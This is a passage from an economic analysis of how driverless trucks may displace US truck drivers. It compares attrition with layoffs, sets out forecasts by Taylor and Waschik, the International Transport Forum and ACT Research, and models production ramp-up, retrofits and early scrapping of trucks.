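- Those with ten years or more kept their jobs until they retired, resigned, died, were promoted or were dismissed for cause.

The award ran for two years, and the union then tried to win the jobs back. The dispute lasted until July 1972, when the railroads and the United Transportation Union, which the firemen's union had joined, agreed to let the job disappear through attrition. Firemen already at work could stay until they retired, left or became engineers.

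This settlement protected the remaining workers from layoffs, but the railroads had to keep paying people they thought they did not need. Attrition can achieve a cut of any size if an employer is willing to wait. A trucking company could also rely on attrition, but a carrier that competes on price with firms that have already dismissed their drivers would find it hard to keep paying its own for long. The railroads had one national agreement that covered most of their competitors, whereas most truckload carriers have no union.

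Protecting existing staff still left some workers worse off. Under the 1963 terms, the most recently hired firemen lost their jobs first, and after 1972 young men who might once have started as firemen had fewer jobs to apply for.

### Who bears a decline by attrition

Without driverless trucks, carriers in the nine-year example would have hired 10.5 people a year for every 100 drivers, or about 95 in all. With driverless trucks, they hire only two, so there are 92 fewer openings, compared with 21 layoffs. Most of those openings would have gone to people who are not yet drivers, many of them young.

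Missing out on a job usually harms people less than losing one. Someone who has never driven a truck has no driving experience to lose and can train for something else. But this harm does not show up in layoff statistics, and it is hard to trace to a particular employer or machine because nobody can name the people carriers would have hired.

Whether young people can find something better depends on which occupations are growing and who can get into them. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024), in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, compared the spread of electricity and assembly lines in US manufacturing after 1900 with the spread of information and communication technology in the US after 1980. They used census data on men aged 16 to 64 to measure each occupation's exposure to the new technology, based on which industries employed its workers. They then followed employment and wages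 in the more exposed occupations for about 40 years.

In the early period, employment in the exposed occupations rose quickly relative to others, and older and younger workers contributed about equally. After 1980, wages in the occupations that relied most on computers rose relative to others for 20 years, but relative employment barely changed until after 2000. When it did rise, the increase came entirely from younger workers, as older workers did not move into these occupations despite the rising pay.

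Adão and colleagues attribute the difference to the skills that the new work required. In 1900, the growing factory jobs involved tasks fairly similar to those that workers elsewhere already did. In 1980, computer-intensive jobs were much less like other work, so experienced workers could not easily switch, and the economy had to wait for new generations to learn the skills. In their model, slow adjustment reduces society's gains from a new technology, and this loss would have been a third smaller if experienced workers had been able to respond strongly to the higher wages.

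The study is about occupations that grew, while trucking would be shrinking. It also covers only men, and two periods are not many to generalize from. But the evidence is directly relevant to what attrition can achieve. If the jobs that grow while trucking shrinks are as far from driving as computer work was from most jobs in 1980, a 50-year-old driver who is laid off will probably not get one, while a 20-year-old who never became a driver might. A decline through fewer hires would then put the burden on the people best able to change direction, whereas layoffs would put much of it on people who are unlikely to.

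### When displaced workers form a queue

Older workers who lose their jobs take longer to find work when many others are looking at the same time. Levy Yeyati builds his model of AI adoption on this point. As a result, 26 percent of displaced workers in his model leave the labor force for good when adoption is faster, compared with 8 percent when it is slower, although total displacement is the same.

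In the model, every displaced worker first enters a state of adjustment, which means searching, retraining or earning a new credential. If U is the number of people in this state and Z is the largest number the economy can return to work in a year, the number who succeed each year is

M = Z(1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

where ρ (rho) is the rate at which people would finish if there were no crowding. Levy Yeyati sets it at 1.26 a year, using the records of a federal program that trains dislocated workers, so an uncrowded worker needs about nine and a half months on average. When few people are waiting, M is close to ρU, and each additional person gets through almost as fast as the others. When many are waiting, M comes close to Z and hardly rises any further.

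In his main scenario, where Z is 2.6 percent of the workforce, the average wait is about a year if 1 percent of the workforce is in adjustment. If 10 percent is, the average wait is almost four years, because people are already returning to work at nearly the maximum rate.

Workers then give up partly because the wait makes a return to work less valuable, and partly because many people finish retraining at about the same time and push down wages in the occupations they enter. From time to time, each worker gets a chance to leave the labor force with some form of support, such as disability insurance or, for older people, a pension. Workers take the chance if it is worth more to them than staying in the queue, so a longer queue leads more of them to leave.

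Each displacement also imposes a cost on other people in the queue. At the peak of the slower path, one more displacement costs society 2.5 years of average earnings, of which 1.3 years fall on others in the queue. Five years after the peak, the cost to others is less than half a year of earnings. An employer that automates at the peak pays none of this cost, so it has no reason to wait until the cost is lower.

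Faster adoption can still be worth it, since the productivity gains also arrive earlier. Levy Yeyati calculates that the faster path raises welfare if full adoption increases labor productivity by more than 7.2 percent. The OECD estimates he uses range from 4.1 to 9.4 percent, so whether faster adoption is better depends on which estimate is right. He values time out of work at 58 percent of the earnings a person gives up. If only market output counts, the required gain is 12 percent.

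Levy Yeyati chose the model's settings so that the 8 percent on the slower path would match a January 2024 survey of displaced workers, so only the rise to 26 percent is a prediction. The survey covers a single point in time, so it cannot show whether the people who were out of the labor force stayed out. The shape of the formula for M is an assumption, and so is Z. For scale, the federal training program trained 37,119 dislocated workers in its 2024 program year, while 2.6 percent of the American workforce is more than four million people. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Z includes every route back to work, and most people who lose a job find another without a government course. But nobody has shown that the economy could return four million displaced workers to jobs each year, or that it could not return more.

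Workers in the model also do not age. The model has a single representative worker, but in the survey, 18 percent of displaced workers aged 55 to 67 had left the labor force, compared with 4 percent of those aged 20 to 34. A driver displaced at 60 who waits four years for retraining has few working years left, while the model's worker has as many years ahead after the wait as before it. Levy Yeyati notes that leaving out aging can overstate lost earnings when waits are long.

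The model also omits attrition, which matters more for a forecast about trucks. It assumes that every job cut adds a displaced worker to the queue. In the nine-year example, attrition covers about 59 of the 80 jobs that carriers cut, so only 21 drivers would lose their jobs and join the queue. The queue would shrink by fewer than 59 people, though, because some of the people whom carriers no longer hire would need training for another occupation and would compete with the dismissed drivers for training places.

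## Forecasts for driverless trucks

Forecasts of how driverless trucks will affect drivers range from fewer than 50,000 layoffs in the United States to more than four million redundant jobs in the United States and Europe combined. Much of the difference is because forecasters count different groups of people, and the rest depends largely on how fast carriers can replace their trucks. Driverless freight service began in Texas in 2025, so company reports now provide a first check on the pace of replacement.

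### A forecast that starts from truck purchases

Taylor and Waschik calculate job loss from the trucks that carriers buy. In their forecasts, every adopting firm converts a ninth of its fleet a year, so the main uncertainty is how soon firms begin. After ten years, 30 percent of firms have begun on the slow path, 60 percent on the medium path and 95 percent on the fast path.

All three paths start in 2021, although Taylor and Waschik state that trucks could not yet do without a driver. They chose the date to explore the consequences, so a reader can substitute another. Their ceiling of 80 percent comes from two older estimates. The McKinsey Global Institute calculated in 2015 that machines could do 81.4 percent of a heavy-truck driver's work. Frey and Osborne gave 79 percent, but that is the probability that computers can take over the occupation, not a share of the work, so only the McKinsey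 figure supports the ceiling.

The number of long-haul drivers, about 539,000, is also an estimate. The United States had 1.85 million heavy-truck drivers, and Taylor and Waschik used a 2002 truck survey to work out how many were long-haul, counting a tractor-trailer as long-haul if it ranged more than 200 miles. By that measure, 51.5 percent of drivers at for-hire carriers, which haul other firms' goods, are long-haul, compared with 8.1 percent at companies that haul their own. Taylor and Waschik used the same survey to estimate that there were 582,000 long-haul tractors.

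They put these numbers into a computable general equilibrium model, a set of equations that finds the prices and wages at which supply meets demand across the whole economy. In the model, a driverless truck costs $100,000 more than an ordinary one at first and $50,000 more later. It saves the driver's pay and some fuel, and it does more work per dollar of equipment because it doesn't have to stop for rest. As trucking gets cheaper, freight moves from rail to road. On the fast path, for-hire trucking carries about 8 percent more in 2050 than it otherwise would, and railroads carry 10.5 percent less. The extra freight gives the remaining drivers some work.

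That response is probably too strong. Taylor and Waschik set the saving on equipment at 45 percent, a McKinsey estimate of how far full autonomy would cut a truck's total cost of ownership. That total normally includes the driver's pay, which the model already counts as a separate saving. The mistake has little effect on layoffs, because around the years when they occur the extra freight grows by about half a percentage point a year, which creates only one or two thousand long-haul driving jobs annually.

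Layoffs occur only on the fast path, where carriers have converted 56 percent of the fleet by 2031 and then lay off drivers for five years. The layoffs peak at almost 10,000 a year in 2033 and 2034, or about 1.4 percent of the long-haul drivers who would otherwise have had jobs, and total fewer than 50,000. Once the conversion is complete, carriers again hire about 20,000 drivers a year for the loads that still need one.

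The paper builds on a 2021 study for the US Department of Transportation, whose estimates were slightly higher. According to FreightWaves' *DOT study predicts no mass layoffs from driverless trucks*, the 2021 study put layoffs at no more than 11,000 a year, or 1.7 percent of long-haul drivers, and called the fast path "very optimistic". Finch Fulton, a former transportation official who had joined a driverless-truck startup, told FreightWaves that today's truckers would probably be able to retire as truckers, partly because carriers replace their fleets slowly.

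### Four million redundant jobs by 2030

The International Transport Forum's *Managing the Transition to Driverless Road Freight Transport* (2017) gives a far larger number. It projects that American and European carriers would need 6.4 million heavy-truck drivers in 2030 if every truck still had one, and that 3.4 to 4.4 million of those jobs would become redundant if carriers adopted driverless trucks quickly. The forum is an intergovernmental think tank linked to the OECD, and groups representing road hauliers, transport workers and European vehicle makers paid for the study.

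The calculation is simple. The International Transport Forum forecast how many kilometers heavy trucks would cover and multiplied this by the number of drivers per million kilometers, which was 8.1 in the United States and 17 in Europe. It then cut the number of drivers in proportion to the share of kilometers that driverless trucks would cover. Two of its scenarios produce the large losses:

- In the "Disruptive" scenario, driverless trucks start on half of long-distance routes in 2021 and in cities in 2022, and spread from there.
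- In the "Regulated" scenario, they may use all long-distance routes from 2028 and cities from 2030, and they carry practically all long-distance freight within three to five years.

Some of the jobs counted as redundant in this calculation would have no driver to dismiss. The International Transport Forum expected only 5.6 million people to be available for the 6.4 million jobs, and it assumed that 65 to 80 percent of potential recruits would stay away once driverless trucks appeared. It still estimated that more than two million drivers could lose their work by 2030.

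The table goes from its figure to that of Taylor and Waschik in steps.

| What the forecaster counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Redundant jobs in the United States and Europe, 2030 (International Transport Forum) | 3.4 to 4.4 million |
| The same, United States only | more than 1.3 million |
| All long-haul driving jobs in the United States that could ever go (80 percent of 539,000) | 431,000 |
| Those that go by the tenth year on the fast path (Taylor and Waschik) | about 260,000 |
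| Layoffs on the fast path | fewer than 50,000 |

The first large reduction comes from geography. The second occurs because the International Transport Forum counts city drivers, whom Taylor and Waschik leave out. Truck replacement lowers the number from 431,000 to 260,000, a smaller reduction than either of those. After ten years, carriers whose trucks last nine years have had time to replace them all once, so the replacement rate no longer limits the total much. The last reduction, the largest in proportion, comes mainly from attrition. Start dates explain little, since Taylor and Waschik also begin in 2021.

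The replacement rate matters much more in the "Regulated" scenario, which has only three years of purchases before the end of 2030. If every new long-haul truck were driverless from the start of 2028, carriers could replace a third of the long-haul fleet by then. Short-haul trucks last about 15 years, so one year of purchases in the cities would replace about 7 percent of them. Yet in this scenario more than half of all driving jobs are redundant by 2030. That could happen only if carriers scrapped many working trucks, or if each driverless truck did several times the work of an ordinary one.

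The "Disruptive" scenario does not exceed this limit as clearly, because carriers would have ten years to replace their trucks. But most of the trucks they bought would have to be driverless starting in the first few years, and service started on only half the routes.

The International Transport Forum cites a forecast by the consultancy KPMG that a quarter of new cars would be highly automated by 2030, and adds that their share of all cars on the road would be much lower. But its truck scenarios project the share of work that driverless trucks would do without first estimating how quickly they would replace existing trucks. The Forum acknowledges that it somewhat overestimates the fall in demand for drivers, because it ignores the extra freight that cheaper trucking would attract.

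### Forecasts for the 2030s and 2040s

Other forecasters put the main effect much later. *Preparing U.S. Workers and Employers for an Autonomous Vehicle Future* (Groshen, Helper and colleagues, 2018) simulates the spread of autonomous cars and trucks over 30 years. Depending on how fast people adopt them, the vehicles eliminate 1.3 to 2.3 million American jobs, or 43,000 to 77,000 a year on average. Large losses begin only after 2030 and peak in the 2040s at about 100,000 jobs a year, which raises the national unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points.

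These totals are not comparable with Taylor and Waschik's 539,000 because they also include people who drive cars and vans for a living. Groshen and colleagues allow for workers who leave voluntarily, and Taylor and Waschik use their attrition rate of 10.5 percent. Groshen and colleagues leave out jobs lost when laid-off drivers spend less in local shops, which makes their estimate too low. They also note that it would be too high if the technology arrives later than they assumed or if employers retrain the workers whose jobs they cut.

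The sociologist Steve Viscelli gave a smaller estimate for trucking in *Driverless?* (2018). He estimated that about 294,000 long-distance drivers were at risk, counting only those whose work involves few specialized tasks. He thought local drivers would most likely bring trailers to hubs beside the motorway, and driverless trucks would haul them between cities. Local work might then add as many jobs as long-distance work lost, or more, but he feared that the new jobs would be worse.

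ACT Research's *Driving Automation*, from about 2022, gives the most explicit fleet forecast. ACT sells forecasts to the trucking industry and uses the page to promote a paid study on the same subject, so it has a commercial reason to present driverless trucks as an important market. ACT expects demand to take off around 2029, with 350,000 driverless tractors in their first years of service by 2032 and about 465,000 by the end of 2040, nearly 21 percent of all tractors. About 430,000 older ones, which may no longer drive themselves, would also be in use by 2040.

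ACT Research estimates that there would be 560,000 to 700,000 fewer truck-driving jobs in 2040. That is 1.2 to 1.5 jobs for each of the 465,000 newer trucks, probably because ACT assumes that a driverless truck runs 20 hours a day, while a driver may drive for only 11. Taylor and Waschik count slightly less than one lost driving job per truck. A forecaster who multiplies a number of trucks by a number of drivers should therefore check how many running hours each number is based on.

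ACT calculated its total by taking all the miles that trucks drive and removing those that seemed unsuitable, such as miles in states that had not authorized driverless trucks and in places with heavy snow. It excluded a further 20 to 25 percent of long-haul and regional work for loads such as livestock, hazardous materials and household moves. This is close to Taylor and Waschik's 20 percent, and ACT arrived at it by listing types of load, so the two estimates support each other to some extent.

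### Could long-haul drivers switch to short-haul work?

Taylor and Waschik conclude that layoffs should not be a significant concern even on the fast path, because long-haul drivers "should always be able to find employment as short-haul truck drivers". Their argument depends on turnover among the roughly 1.31 million short-haul drivers. If 10.5 percent of them leave the occupation each year, 138,000 jobs open up, or about 14 for every long-haul driver laid off in the worst year.

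But other people already fill those openings each year. Carriers that lay off 10,000 long-haul drivers have also stopped hiring, and without driverless trucks they would have hired at least 69,000 people that year. Many of those people would apply for short-haul jobs instead, so the number of extra applicants could be nearer 80,000 than 10,000. Employers would usually choose an experienced driver over a newcomer, so most of the laid-off drivers might well find short-haul jobs, but mainly ones that newcomers would otherwise have taken.

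Taylor and Waschik do not compare the pay. How a driver fared would depend on which short-haul job he found. According to ACT Research, private fleets and less-than-truckload carriers offer better pay and more time at home than the large for-hire carriers, so a driver who moved to one of them could be better off. Viscelli expected the new work between warehouses and motorway hubs to go mostly to badly paid drivers whom companies treat as independent contractors, unless governments intervened. Groshen and colleagues estimated from earlier waves of job loss that each laid-off worker loses about $80,000 in lifetime income. The estimate is for people with about 16 years of work left, and it suggests that finding another job does not make up for losing the first.

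Location is another obstacle. A driver who spends weeks on the road can live in a small town far from any terminal, but a short-haul driver has to live near the work. If the hubs are on the edges of large cities, many long-haul drivers would have to move. Short-haul drivers also have more duties besides driving. The International Transport Forum mentions loading and unloading, dealing with customers and preventing theft. Some of this work is physical, and a driver near retirement may not want it. The average American truck driver was 47.5 years old in 2015.

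Short-haul drivers may also lose work. ACT Research expects that by 2040 only 40 percent of local deliveries, local truckload trips and runs between less-than-truckload terminals will still need a driver. If long-haul layoffs came in the early 2030s, as on Taylor and Waschik's fast path, most short-haul work would probably still need drivers, but if they came around 2040, both groups might be losing work at the same time.

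### Driverless freight by December 2026

Aurora began commercial service between Dallas and Houston on 1 May 2025. By the end of July, its three trucks had driven more than 20,000 miles without a human at the controls and had started to run at night, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *Autonomous Trucking Developments* (2025). Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025) reported that Aurora had five trucks in October 2025 and planned to have ten by the end of the year. Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) put the total at more than 250,000 driverless miles by January 2026.

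Aurora's trucks had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026, according to the robotics blog post *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026). That is about as far as five ordinary trucks drive in a year. Some of those miles may have been driverless in a technical sense but saved no labor, because one of Aurora's partners asked for an observer to ride along, and the carrier still has to pay that person. The new International tractors would make the observer unnecessary, according to Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026).

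After the second quarter of 2026, Aurora still expected to have "a couple hundred" trucks by the end of the year, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Two hundred trucks would be one in every 2,900 long-haul tractors in the country. Taylor and Waschik's fast path, which starts in 2021, has about 120,000 driverless tractors on the road by the end of 2026.

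Kodiak, another American developer, first ran its trucks without drivers away from public highways. Heavy Duty Trucking reported in late 2025 that Atlas Energy Solutions, a supplier to the oil industry, was using ten driverless Kodiak trucks. On the highway, Kodiak's trucks still carry a safety observer. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reported that the company's safety case, the documented argument that the trucks are safe enough to run alone, was 93 percent complete in September. Later that month the company said that its trucks were completing the Dallas–Houston run without the observer taking control. It plans to remove the observer by the end of 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Lines Up Fleets for Driverless Trucking* (2026) reported that at the end of October Kodiak had not yet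 launched driverless highway service but had an agreement for 75 trucks.

Volvo builds a version of its VNL tractor for self-driving systems and works with more than one developer. In October 2026, VNL tractors with Waabi's software began hauling freight for a customer in Texas, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Volvo, Waabi Start Commercial Autonomous Operations in Texas* (2026). Trucks in commercial autonomous service may still have a person in the cab. Volvo plans to build hundreds of VNL tractors with Aurora's system in 2027.

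These dates are later than most forecasters expected. In a 2014 survey that the International Transport Forum cites, the median expert expected highly automated vehicles on American freeways by 2020. ACT assumed that driverless trucks would start running in Texas in 2024, in Arizona and New Mexico in 2025, and in all 48 contiguous states by 2031. They started in Texas a year later than ACT assumed, and about four years later than in the "Disruptive" scenario and in Taylor and Waschik's paths.

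Part of the delay comes from regulation. In 2022, according to ACT Research, the United States had no overarching federal regulation for self-driving trucks, and the states decided whether to allow them. California began issuing permits to test heavy driverless trucks only in August 2026, with Aurora and Kodiak among the first to receive them, according to *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026). The Teamsters, the largest union of American truck drivers, are suing the state's motor vehicle department over the new regulations.

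Driverless trucks must also follow federal operating rules, which were written for human drivers. The 11-hour limit on driving does not restrict them. But another rule requires the driver of a truck stopped on the highway to put out warning triangles, which a truck without a driver cannot do. In October 2025 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking, granted a temporary waiver that allowed flashing beacons on the cab instead. A carrier that buys a truck to use for nine years will probably want a more permanent rule.

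### How fast makers can build the trucks

The driverless share of the fleet can grow only as fast as manufacturers build the trucks and carriers buy them. If carriers keep long-haul tractors for nine years, they replace about 65,000 of the 582,000 tractors each year. Roush's target is to build 1,000 Aurora trucks a year, according to FleetOwner, and production would have to double six times from there to reach 65,000. Because a fifth of long-haul work will still need a driver, carriers may want only about 52,000 driverless tractors a year, but reaching that number would take nearly as many doublings.

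Carriers cannot easily adopt driverless systems faster than they replace their trucks. ACT Research expects developers to sell the systems only in new trucks, because adding them to existing trucks would be hard to certify and too risky.

Suppose makers deliver 1,000 driverless tractors in 2027 and double deliveries every year until they reach 52,000 a year. Suppose also that the fleet stays the same size, trucks last nine years and 10.5 percent of drivers leave the occupation each year. The table shows the result for the 539,000 long-haul drivers.

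| Year | Driverless tractors built | Driverless share of long-haul tractors at year end | Drivers laid off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0 |
| 2029 | 4,000 | 1% | 0 |
| 2031 | 16,000 | 5% | 0 |
| 2033 | 52,000 | 20% | 0 |
| 2035 | 52,000 | 37% | 7,500 |
| 2037 | 52,000 | 55% | 16,000 |
| 2039 | 52,000 | 70% | 20,000 |
| 2041 | 52,000 | 80% | 5,000 |

Layoffs start in 2034, nine years after the first commercial service, and total about 97,000 by 2041. For the first seven years, carriers can make all their job cuts through attrition, and the employment statistics would show little more than weak hiring.

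If Taylor and Waschik's paths start in 2025 instead of 2021, their tenth year is 2034. The driverless share in this example is then 29 percent, close to the 30 percent on their medium path, which leads to no layoffs. The example leads to layoffs because production of driverless tractors rises late and steeply. By 2034 carriers are buying them for all the work that allows it, while on the medium path many firms have not yet begun. The example also leaves out growth in freight, which would lower the number of layoffs. The fleet share in a given year is therefore not enough to forecast whether layoffs will follow.

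Doubling every year for six years would be fast for a product as heavily tested as a truck, but some things favor it. American carriers already buy about 200,000 new tractors a year, so makers have the factories to build the trucks, though they lack the capacity to make and install the self-driving equipment. Volvo installs Aurora's system on its own assembly line, which should be easier to expand than a separate workshop. Aurora's partner Aumovio is due to start making a third generation of the hardware in the second half of 2027. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that even the current generation is cheaper than the last and designed to run a million miles. The equipment should last as long as the truck.

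Demand and funding are less certain. Paxton mentions an agreement for the carrier Hirschbach to buy 500 trucks with Aurora's system. Together with Kodiak's 75, that is about seven months of production at Roush's target rate. Aurora had revenue of $2 million and lost $270 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Transport Topics. To expand, it needs investors willing to cover such losses for several more years.

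Aurora's expectations for 2027 fit the first row of the table. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reports that Aurora expects 2027 revenue to be 150 percent above the level of late 2026. If revenue rose in line with the number of trucks, a fleet of 200 would grow to an average of 500 over the year. Deliveries of 1,000 trucks spread evenly over 2027 would give an average of 700. Revenue could plausibly grow more slowly than the fleet because Aurora plans to switch in 2027 from hauling freight itself to selling driving as a service, which will probably earn it less per truck.

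How quickly production doubles matters more than how many trucks makers build in the first year. If they build 2,000 trucks in 2027 instead of 1,000, production reaches each level in the table about a year earlier. If production doubles every two years instead of every year, it reaches 52,000 trucks a year in 2039 instead of 2033, and the driverless share of long-haul tractors in 2035 is 9 percent instead of 37 percent. ACT's figure of 350,000 trucks by 2032 would require much faster growth, since doubling production every year from 1,000 in 2027 would produce a total of only 63,000 by then.

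## How firms can replace labor faster than machines wear out

The nine-year example assumed that a new truck does the same work as the one it replaces, that nobody converts old trucks, and that carriers run every truck until it wears out. Carriers may depart from any of these assumptions. The table changes one at a time and holds constant the attrition rate and the share of driving that always needs a driver.

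| What carriers do | Jobs cut each year per 100 original drivers | Years until 80 jobs have gone | Layoffs per 100 original drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace trucks only when they wear out, after nine years | 8.9 | 9 | 21 |
| Run each driverless truck twice as many miles and buy as many trucks as before | 17.8 | 4.5 | 46 |
| Also retrofit 5 percent of the fleet each year | 12.9 | 6.2 | 35 |
| Retire trucks after six years | 13.3 | 6 | 38 |

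In the last three rows, job cuts exceed attrition from the first year, so layoffs start then instead of in year three. New firms can also add driverless vehicles without replacing any old ones, as robotaxi companies do.

### Longer running hours

The 20 hours a day that ACT Research assumes for a driverless truck, against 11 for a driver, would let it cover nearly twice as many miles. The utilization multiplier, m, is the number of miles a driverless truck covers for each mile an ordinary truck covers in the same time. If trucks last L years and b is the number of trucks carriers buy as a share of their normal purchases, then

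share of the work converted each year = m × b / L

With m = 2, b = 1 and L = 9, carriers convert 22 percent of the work each year. A fifth of the work always needs a driver, so they cut four-fifths of that 22 percent, or about 18 percent of the original jobs each year.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is the value of b. The amount of freight does not double when trucks can run longer, so a carrier that buys its usual number of trucks soon has too many. For every driverless truck it buys, it must park two working trucks, or one if the other was due to retire. If it buys only enough trucks to cover the miles its worn-out trucks used to run, it buys half as many. Then b is one half, and the share of work converted each year is a ninth, as in the baseline. ACT Research expects something like this, with truck sales falling through the 2030s as each truck does more work.

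The fall in sales might not last. A truck that can run a million miles wears out in four and a half years instead of nine if it covers 222,000 miles a year. A fleet half the size then needs as many new trucks a year as the old fleet did. Sales would halve for about four and a half years, then recover once the first driverless trucks wore out.

In the first years of driverless trucking, b matters less because makers will build far fewer driverless trucks than the number of old trucks carriers retire. A carrier that can get only a few will run them as hard as it can, and each can take over the work of two worn-out trucks. Doubling each truck's miles then has the same effect as doubling production, so each level of job loss arrives about a year sooner.

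Taylor and Waschik do not allow for this. They use the share of trucks converted to calculate how many drivers carriers no longer need, regardless of how far those trucks travel. In their simulation, longer hours count only as a saving on equipment.

The omission could change their main result. On their fast path, carriers convert 6.9 percent of the fleet in 2027, bringing the total to 24.4 percent. If each converted truck did twice the work and carriers bought as many as before, they would convert 13.8 percent of the work that year, after converting 35 percent in earlier years. That would eliminate about a fifth of the remaining driver jobs, twice the attrition rate. Layoffs would begin by 2027, at least five years earlier than in the simulation, and would probably be much larger.

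Whether a truck can double its miles depends mostly on how long it sits idle. A long-haul truck covers 111,000 miles a year, which takes about six hours a day at 50 miles an hour. That is well below the legal limit of 11 hours, so rest rules are only part of what keeps trucks idle. They also wait for loads, warehouse dock space and repairs.

A truck that drives for d hours and then stands for s hours on each trip drives 24d/(d + s) hours a day. A 500-mile trip takes ten hours. With four hours of standing per trip, the truck drives for about 17 hours a day, but with ten hours it drives for only 12, just enough to double the average. Short routes gain less. On the run of about 240 miles between Dallas and Houston, a truck that stands for four hours per trip drives for about 13 hours a day.

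Carriers can shorten the stops by leaving a trailer at the dock and taking another that is already loaded. According to ATRI, truckload carriers had 3.0 trailers for each truck in 2025, and less-than-truckload carriers had 3.3, so many could already do this. An electric truck that charges for two hours after every five hours of driving cannot run more than about 17 hours a day, even if loading takes no time.

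A truck that runs more miles also spends more time in the workshop. Repairs cost carriers 21.5 cents a mile in 2025, or about $24,000 a year for a long-haul truck. Doubling the truck's mileage would double both that bill and the number of workshop visits. ACT Research says that most fleets with demanding customers now trade in their trucks at 400,000 to 500,000 miles, because older ones break down too often to keep to a schedule. It assumes that driverless trucks will stay with their first owner for 600,000 to 750,000 miles, which a truck running double the usual mileage would reach in about three years.

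### Retrofits

Retrofitting adds the new technology to machines already in use, so its pace depends on the supply of kits and workshops, not on how long the machines last. In the nine-year example, carriers have to convert 13.1 percent of the fleet in the first year for job cuts to reach the 10.5 percent threshold. Ordinary replacement converts 11.1 percent, so retrofitting another 2 percent, or about 12,000 of the country's 582,000 long-haul tractors, would be enough.

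The price of a self-driving kit would probably not deter carriers. Taylor and Waschik cite a 2018 McKinsey estimate of $30,000 for a basic kit and up to $100,000 for an advanced one. They also cite a Swedish study by Engholm and colleagues that put the extra cost at 25 percent of the price of a large truck, or about $75,000. According to Truckers News' *Trucking's operational costs reached new high of $2.336 per mile in 2025* (2026), carriers spent an average of 81.8 cents a mile on drivers' wages and 21.0 cents on benefits. At ATRI's average of 85,991 miles per truck, this comes to about $88,000 a year. A $100,000 kit that saved all of it would pay for itself in 14 months, although remote monitoring and the developer's fee would lengthen that.

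Developers of driverless highway trucks nevertheless avoid retrofits, partly because converted trucks are hard to certify. Another reason is that a truck with nobody in the cab needs backup steering, brakes and power, since no driver can take over when one fails. Engineers have to build these backups into the vehicle, which limits the number of models a developer can support. A fleet of used trucks has many models of different ages, and each would need its own engineering and tests.

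Roush's work for Aurora is close to a retrofit, but Roush equips new tractors of a single model, so the work does not convert trucks that carriers already own.

In 2017 Rio Tinto announced that Caterpillar and Komatsu would fit self-driving systems to 48 haul trucks already at work in two of its Australian iron-ore mines. A haul truck costs millions of dollars, so adding a system to one with years of use left is much cheaper than replacing it. A mine also uses few truck models, and its owner controls who drives on its private roads. A highway carrier has none of these advantages, so the mines are weak evidence that highway retrofits will follow. But they show that long-lived machines need not delay automation where one owner controls the whole site.

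### Early scrapping

Early scrapping means retiring a machine that still works because a new one is cheaper to run. The Australian economist W. E. G. Salter set out the rule for it in *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960). A firm should keep an old machine as long as running it, wages included, costs less than buying and running a new one. The firm should ignore what it paid for the old machine, since it cannot get that money back, but count any resale value, which it gives up by keeping the machine.

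The rule can be applied to trucks using ATRI's figures for 2025. Operating a truck cost an average of $2.336 a mile, including $1.028 for the driver and 28.3 cents for the truck itself. In the table, f is what the carrier pays per mile for self-driving, either as a fee or for the equipment.

| Cost per mile | Keep the old truck and its driver | Buy a driverless truck |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's wages and benefits | $1.028 | 0 |
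| Purchase or lease of the truck | already spent | $0.283 |
| Self-driving system | 0 | f |
| Fuel, trailer, repairs, insurance and other costs | $1.025 | $1.025 |
| Total | $2.053 | $1.308 + f |

If f is below 74.5 cents, a carrier saves money by replacing a working truck with a driverless one, even if the old truck has no resale value. A carrier whose truck has worn out has to buy a new one anyway, so it chooses a driverless one at any price up to $1.028. If developers charge between 74.5 cents and $1.028, most old trucks will therefore run until they wear out, and the replacement rate limits how fast driverless trucks spread. If developers charge less than 74.5 cents, carriers can switch before their old trucks wear out.

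Resale value raises the upper limit for early replacement. Suppose a carrier can sell its old truck for an illustrative $50,000, and the truck would otherwise have run another 300,000 miles. Keeping the truck costs an extra 17 cents a mile, so the carrier gains by switching at any f below about 91 cents. ATRI reports that used heavy truck prices hardly changed between January 2024 and January 2026, while consumer prices rose 5.5 percent.

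But the carrier that buys the old truck also needs a driver, so the sale moves the driving job to another firm, often a small one. The job disappears only when the last owner gives up the truck. As more large fleets sell, used prices fall, and small carriers can keep running old trucks more cheaply. The lower figure of 74.5 cents is therefore the better guide for forecasting national job loss.

The equipment would use up part of that, since a $100,000 system that lasts 500,000 miles costs 20 cents a mile before interest. The other 54.5 cents would have to cover remote monitoring, inspections, the developer's profit and any local driver who takes the trailer to and from the highway. Tariffs have also raised the price of new trucks by as much as $35,000, making them more expensive than the average in ATRI's figures. Spread over 500,000 miles, that increase lowers the limit by up to another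 7 cents a mile.

Developers may be able to offer a price low enough to justify early scrapping and still decide not to. While driverless trucks are scarce, a developer can find enough customers among carriers replacing worn-out trucks, who will pay nearly as much as a driver costs. Large-scale early scrapping probably won't happen until factories can supply more driverless trucks than carriers retire, or until several developers compete on price.

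Carriers would also need money to buy the new tractors. ATRI (2026) put operating margins in the truckload sector below 1 percent in 2025, and only less-than-truckload carriers and fleets of more than 1,000 trucks had healthy margins, so the large fleets could afford to move first. But replacing the 466,000 long-haul tractors whose work could be automated would take about 155,000 new tractors a year for three years, most of the 200,000 that all American carriers now buy annually.

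Drivers could slow the process by accepting lower pay. If they took a 20 percent cut, an old truck would cost about $1.85 a mile to run, and a carrier would scrap it only if f were below 54 cents. An owner-operator, who drives his own truck, might accept even lower pay before quitting. Some of the harm to drivers would then be lower earnings rather than lost jobs.

### Robotaxis

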